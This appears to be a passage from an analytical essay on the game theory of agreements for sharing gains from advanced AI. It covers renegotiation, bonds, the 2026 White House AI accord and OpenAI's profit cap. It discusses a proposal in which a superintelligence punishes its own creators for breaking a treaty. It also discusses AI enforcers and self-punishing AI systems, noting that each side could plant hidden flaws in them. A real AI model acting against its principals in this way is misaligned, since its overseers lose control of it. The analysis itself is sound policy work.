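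Their other main example of betrayal is Bengal, where the East India Company helped the military commander Mir Jafar become ruler in 1757, replaced him in 1760, and controlled the province's revenue by 1765. They contrast this with the many rulers who rewarded foreign supporters generously when they no longer had to.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain such loyalty by evolution. A good reputation brings benefits in the distant future, and natural selection could more easily produce a general dislike of cheating than an instinct to keep promises only when cheating would be discovered. This would also help to explain why so many people kept their word in anonymous experiments. A dislike of cheating gives a weak party some hope that an agreement will be kept even in the last round, though they add that cultures differ in how far they extend this loyalty to strangers.

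### Growing in step

Rivals could instead try to prevent a last round. Forethought suggests that two great powers agree to grow in proportion, roughly keeping their initial balance of strength. If one grew too fast or tried to take more than its share, the other would retaliate. Because the rivalry would continue after a breach, each side could answer small violations with small punishments.

One simple policy for such a game is tit for tat, which is to cooperate at first and then copy the other side's last move. It does well against many other policies because a player using it never defects first, always retaliates after a breach, and cooperates again once the rival does. But it still depends on there being a next round.

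Forethought gives three conditions for growth in step to work. Each side must be able to observe the other's resources and strategic capabilities well enough, no single breach must be decisive, and both sides must be patient enough to value future cooperation above an immediate gain. Any self-enforcing agreement depends on this last condition.

Arms control offers a precedent for this. The SALT and START nuclear treaties relied on satellites to show each side what weapons the other had, and START also used inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that each country remained vulnerable to the other's missiles and had less to gain from attacking. Forethought infers that rivals in AI might both want to preserve some way of disabling each other's systems. It cites Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, as one version of this idea.

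The contest for 10,000 units gives a rough measure of how large a breach is too large. If a breach would restart the contest, it benefits the breaker only if it raises their chance of winning above about 92.5%, the point at which a side prefers the contest to an even split. That threshold falls to about 73% if nuclear weapons let the loser keep 1,000 units. Mutual vulnerability therefore makes victory harder but a failed attempt less damaging.

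Forethought's main worry is that the technologies that would let one side break away might be easy to accumulate in secret and hard for the other side to monitor. The other side can't punish a buildup it hasn't detected, and by the time it sees the result, it may be too late.

Dividing the path to dominance into several steps would make a secret attempt more likely to be noticed. If a side needed four separate secret gains and each had a 50% chance of being noticed, it would complete all four undetected only one time in sixteen, compared with half the time for a single secret breakthrough that had the same effect. This assumes that the four chances are independent, but a side that has learned to hide one project can probably hide the next.

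Growth in step requires the leading side not to extend its lead. Like an even split, it is therefore easier to agree on while the odds are close to even. It also depends on each side being willing to carry out its threats, even when retaliation would hurt both.

### Punishing a breach by more than it gained

In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) proposes a widely endorsed public statement that anyone who breaks an agreement on developing superintelligence should lose more than they gained from the breach. The superintelligence itself would impose the penalty, so even a party that wins could be punished. It would probably know about the statement from its training data, and could punish the people who created it by breaking the agreement, or refuse to reward them.

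This resembles Hobbes's other kind of covenant, in which a power above both parties can make them keep their agreement. The statement would strengthen whatever treaty or norm countries and companies had agreed on, without setting any rules of its own.

How large the penalty has to be depends on how likely it is. If a breach gains g and the breaker faces a total loss of F with probability d, the expected loss exceeds the gain only if

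d × F > g

A total loss slightly larger than the gain would deter a breach only if punishment were almost certain. If the chance of punishment were 50%, the loss would have to be more than twice the gain.

Manheim argues that a friendly, cooperative superintelligence would take away its creators' advantage. If it doesn't care about past commitments, its creators cannot trust it, and building it would be disastrous for them too.

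The second half of this argument is doubtful, because a system could ignore a treaty on its creators' orders and still obey them reliably. Manheim considers a superintelligence that serves its creators' intentions and ignores everyone else's agreements, and calls it untrustworthy. But creators who thought they could build such a system would have little to fear from the statement. Those who were unsure might hesitate, and Manheim claims only that wide acceptance would shift incentives "at least marginally".

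A superintelligence that wanted to enforce the agreement would also have to work out who broke it. Rivals often accuse each other of cheating first, and a government that believed its rival had already cheated might expect the system to take its side. The proposal would be more useful if the agreement's terms were precise enough for an outsider to tell when someone had broken them.

### The White House accord of September 2026

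A recent pledge among AI companies relies mainly on reputation. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. They did not agree to share anything with whichever company falls behind, so the accord, unlike the draw, does not insure them against that outcome. But each company made a promise that it may later want to break.

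According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether these work, and set up board committees to review the auditor's reports. These steps are voluntary, though the text says it may later make sense to turn them into law. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcement.

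*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also gave a Hobbesian reason to expect compliance, saying that if something goes wrong, "their companies are at stake", and that the companies would be "policing each other".

Reputation and retaliation can work only if outsiders can recognise a breach. That was difficult with the original text, which set no dates and used broad terms. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This makes a breach harder to identify, because a company can set a standard it will almost certainly meet.

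*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists some deadlines the companies agreed to in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to have a committee of its board meet to review compliance. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline. But the pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work.

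Others would then have to respond to a breach by withholding something the company values. Customers, investors, employees and the government could all do this today, and a company would stand out if it were the only one to refuse an audit. If all six companies fell short together, none would stand out, and they would have little reason to police one another. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed.

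The temptation to break the accord is probably small for now. Rugaber and colleagues observe that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised to. Hiring an auditor costs a large AI company very little, but following the auditor's advice to hold back a model could mean giving up a large lead. If all six companies meet the deadlines, outsiders will have learned little about what any of them would do with a decisive lead, because even an opportunist would comply while it still needed customers and investors.

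## Reopening the agreement after the reveal

An agreement can fail after the reveal even when the parties keep talking. If one of them breaks it, both may prefer to skip the punishment and carry on, and the threat of punishment won't deter a party that expects this. A strong party that hasn't broken the agreement may also demand better terms and threaten to leave if it doesn't get them.

### When both parties would rather forgive

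An exercise in Ray's *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (2006) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the player choosing the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the players agree to cooperate until someone defects, and then to defect forever. A player who defects gains 1 at once and loses 1 in every later round. The later losses have a present value of δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, so the threat deters defection if δ is at least one half. The agreement is then self-enforcing (subgame-perfect), because neither player would back out of the punishment alone. A player who cooperated while the other defected would get 0 instead of 1.

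But the two players can agree to abandon the plan. At a discount factor of 0.8, permanent defection is worth 5 to each of them and permanent cooperation is worth 10. If one player defects and then proposes to resume cooperating, the victim doubles its payoff by agreeing. A player who foresees this will defect, keep the extra 1, and ask for forgiveness.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, call a subgame-perfect agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if no course of play it prescribes after one history is strictly worse for both players than a course it prescribes after another. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently published the same definition that year and called it internal consistency. An agreement that sustains cooperation by threatening permanent defection fails this test, because it also prescribes cooperation, which both players prefer.

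The test is weak because it compares the parts of an agreement only with each other. A plan for both players to defect in every round, whatever happens, passes because it contains nothing better to switch to. Farrell and Maskin therefore also define strong renegotiation-proofness, which requires that no other weakly renegotiation-proof agreement would be better for both players at any point. Some games have no agreement that meets this requirement.

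Being able to talk again can leave both players worse off. In another of Ray's examples, two players play two rounds. They could earn 4 each in the first round by threatening to follow any breach with a second round worth 1 each instead of 3 each. But if they can talk before the second round, they will choose the outcome worth 3 each whatever happened in the first, so the threat is not credible and they cannot sustain the first-round outcome worth 4 each.

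### One round of penance

A punishment survives renegotiation if the victim gains from carrying it out. Suppose that after a breach, the breaker has to cooperate for one round while the victim defects, and then both go back to cooperating. The breaker gets 0 in that round and the victim gets 3. If the breaker refuses, the punishment starts again in the next round.

Defecting gives the breaker 1 more now and 2 less in the next round, so the penance deters defection if 2δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/2. The breaker is willing to carry out the penance under the same condition, because refusing would give it 1 instead of 0 in the current round but 0 instead of 2 in the next. The victim gets 3 during the penance instead of 2, so it will reject any proposal to skip the penance.

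At a discount factor of 0.8, the breaker gets 8 and the victim gets 11 from the penance and the cooperation that follows, whereas each would get 10 if they forgot the breach. No other sequence of moves would give the breaker more than 8 and the victim more than 11, so the agreement is also strongly renegotiation-proof.

Being able to renegotiate doesn't make cooperation harder to sustain here, since the threat of permanent defection also needed a discount factor of one half. Farrell and Maskin credit this result to Eric van Damme and warn that it is unusual. They also study two firms that compete on price and agree to split a monopoly's profit. If the firms are patient and cannot renegotiate, they can sustain almost any split. If they can renegotiate, each needs at least about 32% of the profit. To punish a firm with a smaller share, the other firm would have to push that firm's profit below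 its agreed share while still earning its own larger share, but prices low enough to do this would reduce its own profit too much. When the firms choose quantities instead of prices, the minimum share is one ninth. Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, corrected an error in the proof of the theorem behind these results without changing the conditions for an agreement to survive.

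The repeated draw of 100 and 25 units needs a similar repair. The self-enforcing version relied on the threat of ending all sharing for good after any breach. Each party would lose 0.406 per period on average if that threat were carried out, so both would want to cancel it. They could agree instead that a party that refuses to share gets no help when it is weak until it has been strong again and given its 37.5 units.

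Let D be how much worse this penance is for the breaker than equal sharing. In the next period, there is a 50% chance that the breaker is strong, pays, and ends the penance. Otherwise it is weak, gets 5 instead of 7.906, and the penance continues. So

D = ½(2.906 + δD), which gives D = 1.453/(1 − δ/2)

A strong party that refuses to pay gains 2.094 now and loses δD. The gain and the loss are equal when δ is about 0.838, the same threshold as before. The victim has no reason to waive the punishment, because it keeps all 100 units whenever it is strong during the penance.

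If the players can also pay each other, the breaker may bargain its punishment down. In the prisoner's dilemma at a discount factor of 0.8, the players get 19 in total under the penance and would get 20 by cooperating, so both would prefer to keep cooperating while the breaker pays a fine. If the breaker bargains well enough to keep all of the extra 1, it ends up with 9 instead of 8. It then loses only 0.8 × (10 − 9) = 0.8 from the breach, less than the 1 it gained. Miller and Watson, who model renegotiation as bargaining, find that how well the players can do depends critically on their relative bargaining power, so a strong party that still needs the weak one may be hard to punish.

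Farrell and Maskin also doubt that their definitions suit agreements among three or more parties, because some of the parties could renegotiate without the rest.

### Why a party with a decisive advantage would refuse

The breaker does penance only to get back into the agreement. Suppose it could get s in every round by staying out. With a discount factor of δ, penance followed by cooperation is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) to the breaker, and staying out is worth s/(1 − δ). It will therefore do penance only if s is at most 2δ, which is 1.6 when δ is 0.8.

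In the original game, s is 1. A party with a decisive advantage might be able to take 2.5 in every round whatever the other did. That is more than cooperation yields, so the party would have no interest in being forgiven. The punishment can also fail when the advantage is smaller. A party that could get 1.8 alone would still prefer cooperation to staying out, but it would not accept a round at 0 to resume cooperating.

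Renegotiation-proof terms solve a problem between parties that still need each other. A party with a decisive advantage would therefore accept punishment for breaking the agreement only if someone else could penalize it for refusing, or if it valued keeping its word for its own sake.

### Demanding new terms

Cancelling a punishment benefits both parties, whereas demanding new terms can benefit the strong party alone. The weak party may still agree if refusing would leave it with even less.

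In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls rules out demands to reopen the agreement once the parties have chosen their principles, because the choice is final and the principles must settle any later dispute. Everyone's interests were already counted in that choice, so nobody can ask to have them counted again because they dislike the result. By this reasoning, the strong party in the draw has no new argument after the reveal, since it knew beforehand that it might draw 100 units and want to keep them.

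In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), the economist James Buchanan imagines people without laws, who put effort into seizing goods and guarding them until no one would gain by doing more or less of either. He calls the resulting holdings the natural distribution. Everyone can gain by agreeing to disarm and respect property, but each person judges the terms against what they could expect if order broke down. If some people later grow stronger, they expect more from a new agreement, and the old terms become harder to sustain unless they change in those people's favor.

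Suppose that each party would lose 10 units if the agreement broke down after the draw. The strong party would be left with 90 and the weak party with 15, so each would accept any settlement that gave it more. If they split the 20 units saved by settling equally, they end up with 100 and 25, which is what they would have had without any agreement. Both parties therefore have a reason to settle, but the settlement doesn't preserve the insurance. If the strong party were the better bargainer, the weak one could end up with less than 25. Forethought similarly expects that bargaining after the reveal will follow each side's threats and outside options.

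Rawls and Buchanan can both be right, since Rawls's claim is about what the parties may fairly demand and Buchanan's is about which terms will last. A weak party should plan for the pressure Buchanan describes, but Rawls's argument may still help it persuade third parties that the strong party's demand is unfair.

The economist Ken Binmore allows anyone to reopen the terms, but only by sending everyone back behind the veil of ignorance. He develops this argument in *Game Theory and the Social Contract*, published in two volumes in 1994 and 1998. Suppose the parties agreed that a coin toss would give one of them 80 units and the other 45. The one with 45 would immediately call for another toss. The same would happen under any unequal terms, and only 62.5 units each would leave neither party wanting to try again. Binmore concludes that people who can always return to the veil will settle on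 something close to Rawls's equal shares. In his view, Harsanyi's utilitarian result needs an outside enforcer to hold the loser to the toss. (The shares are equal in units here because both parties have the same utility function. In general, Binmore's answer depends on how people compare one another's utilities.)

However, Binmore treats fairness as a way of choosing among arrangements that are already self-enforcing, so his argument cannot help a weak party when no such arrangement would give that party anything. The lesson for someone drafting an agreement is to consider when the parties can reopen it. The terms will tend towards equal shares if they reopen it while neither knows who will be strong, and towards what each could get alone if they reopen it afterwards.

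### Fixed terms with review dates

Forethought suggests that great powers could begin with an agreement covering only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, and promise to negotiate about the rest near the end of that period. This would limit the damage if either side had misjudged its interests or if its aims later changed. Forethought cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 as a precedent. It provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would prove, and they might not have signed without that provision.

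The date passed in 1991 without any country calling for a review conference, and that year the parties signed a protocol banning mining. This is encouraging, but no country could have taken the continent's resources for itself.

Forethought points out that if one side is stronger at the review, the new terms will reflect its strength, and the parties will lose much of the benefit of a longer agreement. Suppose the draw fixes the parties' positions permanently, their discount factor is 0.9 per period, and something forces the strong party to share equally until the review. If the strong party keeps everything after that, a review after ten periods preserves about 65% of the ex ante gain (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65), and a review after 20 periods preserves about 88%.

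A known review date also gives each side a reason to race for the stronger bargaining position, and Forethought warns that this could make the original agreement collapse. The parties could reduce the danger by holding reviews early, while the odds are still close to even, and by keeping the existing terms if they can't agree on new ones.

### An agreed price for leaving

The parties could also agree in advance on a penalty for leaving. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, proposed contracts for automated negotiation that either side can leave at any time by paying the other a preset penalty. Raising the penalty moves the parties from being almost free to leave to being firmly committed.

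The usual alternative to a preset penalty is a contract that sets different duties for different events. Sandholm and Lesser object that the parties may not foresee every event that matters, and that the combinations of events soon become too numerous to manage. If only one party can observe an event, that party may lie about whether it happened. With a preset penalty, each party decides for itself whether leaving is worth the penalty.

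Their model has two risk-neutral parties who may each receive a better offer from someone else after signing. They show that the option to leave by paying a penalty can raise both parties' expected payoffs, and can make deals possible that neither would sign if the commitment were absolute. This holds even though a party that wants to leave may strategically wait, hoping the other will leave first so that it collects the penalty instead of paying it. Both may therefore stay in a contract they would do better to end.

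In the draw, the weak party never wants to leave, so neither party waits for the other to do so. The strong party will leave if the penalty is below 37.5 units, pay it and keep the rest. A penalty of 28 units therefore has the same effect as an agreement to hand over 28 units, and a penalty above 37.5 has the same effect as equal sharing. As long as the total stays fixed at 125 units, the option to leave adds nothing that a sharing agreement could not achieve.

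The option to leave by paying a penalty becomes valuable if leaving increases the total. Suppose the strong party has 100 units, the weak party has 25, and they have agreed to split everything equally. The strong party then discovers that it could turn its 100 units into 140 if it kept them together. If it paid the weak party a penalty of 50 to leave, it would have 90 units and the weak party would have 75. Both would be better off than with 62.5 each, and they wouldn't have to bargain while one of them was much stronger.

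Sandholm and Lesser note that a penalty can increase over time or depend on events. The parties to the draw could start with a low penalty, so that either could correct an early misjudgement cheaply, and raise it before the reveal. But the strong party would have to pay after it has become strong. Unless the weak party already holds the money or someone can collect it, the penalty is another promise the strong party can break.

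### Voiding for mistakes but not for regret

A strong party that wants to leave an agreement without paying may claim that it misjudged the agreement, but some parties really do misjudge what they agree to. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums.

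Courts can release someone from a contract because of duress, mistake or extreme unfairness, but not because of poor judgement alone. Forethought considers broader grounds for release from agreements about the period after advanced AI arrives. A judge could void an agreement that was a serious mistake when a party signed it, but not one that the party only came to regret later. The parties could also agree in advance to let a future AI model decide whether the agreement was unwise. Forethought thinks these models might weigh the claims more fairly than people do, but it leaves open who should judge and by what standard.

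Setting the deadline for complaints before the reveal would make the judge's task easier, because a party that asks to void the agreement then doesn't yet know whether it would gain by doing so. After the reveal, nearly every complaint will come from the strong party. But an early deadline would rule out complaints about mistakes discovered later, which may be the most serious ones.

Forethought also suggests limiting how much anyone can commit, for example to 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. This would reduce the harm from a bad decision without anyone having to decide who made a mistake, but it would also limit the insurance. In the draw, if a strong party could commit only 10% of its 100 units, the weak party would end up with 35.

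### Forbidding renegotiation

To avoid the trouble that reopening an agreement causes, the parties might add a clause that forbids it. Courts generally refuse to enforce such clauses, according to *Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026). The paper cites *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration Co.*, a 1919 New York case in which Justice Cardozo wrote, "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." The parties can change the clause that forbids changes like any other clause.

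Attar and colleagues propose a contract that discourages renegotiation without forbidding it. Their example is an employer who pays a worker more for a good result, to encourage effort. After the worker has made the effort but before anyone knows the result, the variable pay exposes her to risk and can no longer affect how hard she works. Both would gain by switching to fixed pay. But if she expects this switch, she has no reason to work hard.

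Under the proposed contract, the worker can secretly report that the employer has offered new terms. The contract then tosses a coin, shows the result only to her, and makes her original terms better or worse accordingly. She accepts the employer's offer only if her original terms got worse, and otherwise keeps the improved terms. This makes an offer so expensive for the employer that he never makes one. The messages stay secret until the contract takes effect and then become verifiable. Attar and colleagues wrote a working version as a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain.

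The method prevents changes that both sides want, such as cancelling the punishment in the prisoner's dilemma. It assumes that the original contract takes effect unless both sides agree to replace it, so it offers little protection against a strong party that can refuse to carry it out.

Public opinion might protect the original terms when courts will not. Farrell and Maskin describe a model by Peter DeMarzo in which a social norm lets any party insist on returning to the original agreement at any time, so new terms last only as long as everyone prefers them. A weak party that gave way under pressure could later go back to the old terms, if the strong party still felt bound by the norm.

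### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI's 2019 promise to limit investors' returns shows what can happen when an agreement has no fixed rules for reopening it. OpenAI was a nonprofit that needed billions of dollars for computing power, so it created a company in which investors could buy stakes. OpenAI (2019) said that the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and that anything above the investors' and employees' caps would belong to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million could receive no more than $1 billion. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as writing that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world".

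Nobody knew in 2019 whether OpenAI would ever make such profits, and the investors agreed to give up most of them if it did. In that respect they resemble the party that draws 100 units. However, the cap was a condition of investing, and the public had not promised the investors anything if the company failed.

The terms may have started to loosen before OpenAI proposed removing the profit cap. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, though OpenAI had not acknowledged this. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would grow to more than 600 times after ten years.

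In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would replace the capped stakes with ordinary shares, and the change took effect that October. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for further shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The nonprofit also kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

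In a letter to employees, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave two main reasons for ending the cap. It had made sense when it looked as if one AI project might dominate, but there were now many strong companies. OpenAI would also need hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions, to make its services widely available. Fortune (2025) reported that he also expected better access to capital to make mergers and acquisitions easier. OpenAI's lawyers wrote to California's attorney general that many potential investors had turned the company down because its structure didn't offer ordinary shares (*Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature*, 2025). The investments OpenAI did secure were conditional on changing the structure soon.

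If competition had made enormous profits unlikely, as Altman's first reason implies, the cap would rarely have applied, and keeping it would have cost investors little. His second reason, the need for money, is a better explanation, though in their letter the lawyers blame the unusual structure as a whole and not the cap alone.

The exchange helps the nonprofit in some outcomes and hurts it in others. Suppose the caps limited investors and employees to $300 billion in total. This figure is invented, because OpenAI has not published the real one. The table leaves out the warrant and a stake of about 2% that the nonprofit reportedly held before.

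| Value to divide | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $0 | $78 billion |
| $405 billion | $105 billion | $105 billion |
| $1 trillion | $700 billion | $260 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2.7 trillion | $780 billion |

The nonprofit gains if the company does moderately well and loses the most if it does extremely well, which is the outcome the cap was meant for. If the number of shares stayed the same, the warrant would start to make up for this only once the company was worth more than roughly $5 trillion. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), stresses that the nonprofit now has a direct path to large resources before artificial general intelligence arrives.

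Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the plan, calls the outcome a loss for the public unless the shares and the warrant together match the expected value of what the nonprofit gave up. The critics consider this unlikely. The blogger thezvi estimates in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the restructuring took hundreds of billions of dollars from the nonprofit. Both judgements depend on how likely the company is to make extreme profits, which was still uncertain when the terms changed.

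The bargaining partly fits Buchanan's account. Investors could take their money elsewhere, and OpenAI feared falling behind its competitors, so the terms shifted in the investors' favour. Not For Private Gain notes that the nonprofit's stake under discussion in January 2025 was reportedly worth about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company. The original plan would also have removed the nonprofit's control. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware could object to the plan, and they partly reversed this shift by obtaining 20 concessions, including one that lets a committee of the nonprofit halt the release of a model.

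OpenAI said in 2019 that only directors without a financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with its mission. It also said it "may update our implementation as the world changes", but it did not set a price for lifting the cap on investors' returns, which the public could have compared with the 26% stake the nonprofit later received. OpenAI has not disclosed the full details of the caps or the economics of the nonprofit's warrant, so outsiders cannot calculate whether the nonprofit received fair value.

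## Binding oneself by outside means

A strong party can easily reopen an agreement if it controls the terms. A party can make its promise credible by giving up that control before the reveal, which it does by arranging for something outside itself to prevent or penalize a breach.

### Ulysses and the right to be sued

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he begs for release. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) to explain what it means to bind oneself. On his account, people bind themselves by doing something now that makes a particular later choice more likely. The action has to work through some process in the outside world, so a private resolution to sail past the Sirens would not count.

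The economist Thomas Schelling was more interested in people who bind themselves to influence others. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he describes a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe him. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could confess to something shameful, which the kidnapper could reveal if the prisoner broke his promise. He also points out that the law gives corporations the right to be sued. Although no company wants a lawsuit, this right allows companies to borrow, because nobody would lend to a company that they could not sue.

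The parties to the draw of 100 and 25 units need Schelling's kind of binding. Ulysses is glad he was tied up once the ship has passed the Sirens, but the strong party never benefits from being bound itself. It agrees to be bound only to get the other party to do the same, so the other party has to be able to see that it is bound.

In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster came to doubt that constitutions are a form of self-binding, because the people who write them are often binding others. A treaty also binds others if the government that signed it has left office by the time the country learns how strong it is.

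Kydland and Prescott, whose flood plain example showed how governments come to abandon their best policies, proposed binding governments with a delay. Congress would write rules for monetary and fiscal policy that took effect two years later. A delay would also help in the repeated draw, where chance picks the strong party again each period. Suppose a party must give one period's notice before leaving and keep paying in the meantime. The strong party could then escape only future draws, in which it is as likely to be weak as strong, so leaving would lower its expected utility by 0.406 per period. If the same party stays strong permanently, notice only postpones the breach. In both cases, something still has to make the party pay during the notice period.

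### Four tests for a device

A commitment device has to pass four tests to hold a strong party to its agreement:

1. It is in place before the reveal.
2. It costs the breaker more than the temptation is worth.
3. The strong party cannot remove it.
4. The others can see that it works.

Ulysses needed the wax in his crew's ears as much as the ropes, because if they could hear him, he could order them to untie him. The fourth test is easy to neglect. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to launch a nuclear counterattack even if its leaders were dead. But it kept the system secret, so the system could not deter anyone who didn't know about it.

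### How large a bond has to be

A bond is a sum that a party loses if it breaks the agreement. Suppose both parties to the draw post a bond of B units, and a breach leads to forfeiture with probability f. The strong party gets a utility of √62.5, or 7.906, by sharing. If it keeps everything, it has either 100 units or 100 − B. It will share if

(1 − f) × 10 + f × √(100 − B) ≤ 7.906

Solving for B gives the smallest bond that deters a breach:

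B = 100 − (10 − 2.094/f)²

| Chance of forfeiture after a breach | Smallest bond that works |
|---|---|
| 100% | 37.5 |
| 75% | 48.1 |
| 50% | 66.2 |
| 25% | 97.4 |
| Below about 21% | None, even if the party would lose all 100 units |

If forfeiture is certain, the bond only has to match the payment. If the chance of forfeiture is 50%, the bond has to be almost 1.8 times the payment. Risk aversion makes deterrence easier. A party that valued every unit equally would need a bond of 75 units at a 50% chance, and no bond could deter it if the chance were below 37.5%.

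Making forfeiture more likely can therefore deter a breach as much as raising the penalty. If two devices each punished a breach 30% of the time and failed independently, at least one would work 51% of the time. The bond needed would fall from about 91 units to 65.

### Wealth that does not exist yet

The simplest way to post a bond is escrow, in which a neutral agent holds the money and releases it when the agreed conditions occur. Escrow passes the third test because the strong party cannot withhold money it no longer holds. But neither party has 100 units to deposit before the draw.

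The problem is worse in the contest for 10,000 units, where Forethought supposes that the United States and China control only 10 units each today. If both put everything they have in escrow, to be paid to the loser, the loser would end up with 21 units instead of 1, compared with 5,000 under an even split. Because the first few units matter so much to a party with logarithmic utility, this small fund would still provide about 39% of the ex ante gain from an even split, but only if the winner left the escrow agent and the loser's 21 units alone.

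How well escrow works also depends on how people will acquire the new wealth. Forethought considers a future in which stars become property. If governments auction them, someone with twice as much money before the auction can buy twice as many, so money in escrow today could back an agreement about stars. If a government instead gives every citizen an equal tradable claim, today's savings might be tiny compared with the value of those claims. People would then have to promise future income, and courts in most common law countries generally won't let anyone assign income from a contract that doesn't exist yet.

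Companies, unlike states, can issue shares, which offer a partial way around this because they exist today even if the profits do not. If the parties to the draw were companies, each could give half of its shares to the other beforehand. Each would then own half of both companies, a holding worth 62.5 units whichever one did well, and the stronger company would have nothing more to hand over. Competition authorities might object, and the stronger company's managers could still try to move its profits elsewhere.

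### Courts and hostages

Companies can also rely on courts. If a company breaks an agreement, a court can seize its wealth once that wealth exists. This requires a court with power over the strong party. Great powers have no such court, and a company might become rich enough to defeat or corrupt one.

Before there were international courts, rulers exchanged hostages. The economist Oliver Williamson, in *Credible Commitments* (1983), applied the idea to trade and noted that the best hostage is valuable to the giver but worthless to the holder, who may otherwise be tempted to keep it. In the draw, a hostage would work only if it were worth at least 37.5 units to the strong party and the weak party could hold on to it after the reveal.

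In 1360, England released the captured King John II of France in return for the promise of a huge ransom, and took hostages, including his son Louis, until France paid. Louis escaped in 1363. King John then went back to England and died there in captivity the following year. The hostage guarantee had failed, but the king still considered himself bound by the agreement. A party with a decisive advantage might be able to rescue its hostages by force, and the weaker party would then have to rely on the stronger one having a similar sense of honour.

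### Enforcers, self-punishing systems and mergers

Forethought suggests that advanced AI could make new kinds of enforcement possible between great powers. For example, the United States and China could together build an impartial military force controlled by AI systems that would enforce their agreement and otherwise keep order.

Such a force could work without being stronger than both sides. In the contest for 10,000 units, a chance above 7.5% of ending up with 1 unit would deter a winner with logarithmic utility, so an enforcer that would defeat the winner one time in ten would be enough. Deterring a winner that valued every unit equally would take about a 50% chance of defeat.

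The traditional objection to a world police force is that everyone would try to capture it. Forethought replies that an AI enforcer's motives could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify, because both sides would have designed it. This claim is the most doubtful step in the proposal. Joint design lets each side check the other's work, but it also gives each side a chance to plant a flaw that only it knows about. The two sides would also have to finish the enforcer and trust it before either had pulled ahead.

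Forethought's second proposal is for each side to build a system that punishes its own side if it breaks the agreement. An AI would control something able to do enough damage at home to make a breach unprofitable, and the other side would inspect the system. A similar system could respond to the other side's breaches, like Dead Hand but in proportion to the offence.

These systems do worst on the third and fourth tests. The strong party owns the machine that is supposed to punish it, and Forethought concedes that the other side might find it hard to verify what the machine would do. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with ordinary AI agents. If a commitment depends on how a developer has modified an agent, the agent's user may be able to escape the commitment by shutting the agent down.

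The machine might also punish a party that has done nothing wrong. If it penalised 5% of strong parties that had shared, sharing would be less attractive, so the penalty for a breach would have to rise from 37.5 units to about 40. The false alarms would remove about a fifth of what each party gained from the agreement.

Smart contracts on a blockchain avoid some of these problems because neither party runs them alone. But Chan and colleagues note that a smart contract can settle matters that depend on outside facts only if it has a reliable digital source for them. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes further failures. Whoever decides the order of transactions can see what others intend and act first, and parties can feed false information into a device that otherwise works correctly.

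Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways to make such a device trustworthy. One is to prove cryptographically that a program ran as promised. In 2023, this was possible for AI models about as large as GPT-2, an early language model, but it made them 10 to 20 times slower. The other is to watch for cheating and punish it, which was more common because it took fewer resources. Sun and colleagues warn that this method fails when a rare breach would bring an enormous payoff. A decisive advantage is such a payoff, so even if a device works well in everyday trade, the weak party may have little evidence about whether it would hold after the reveal.

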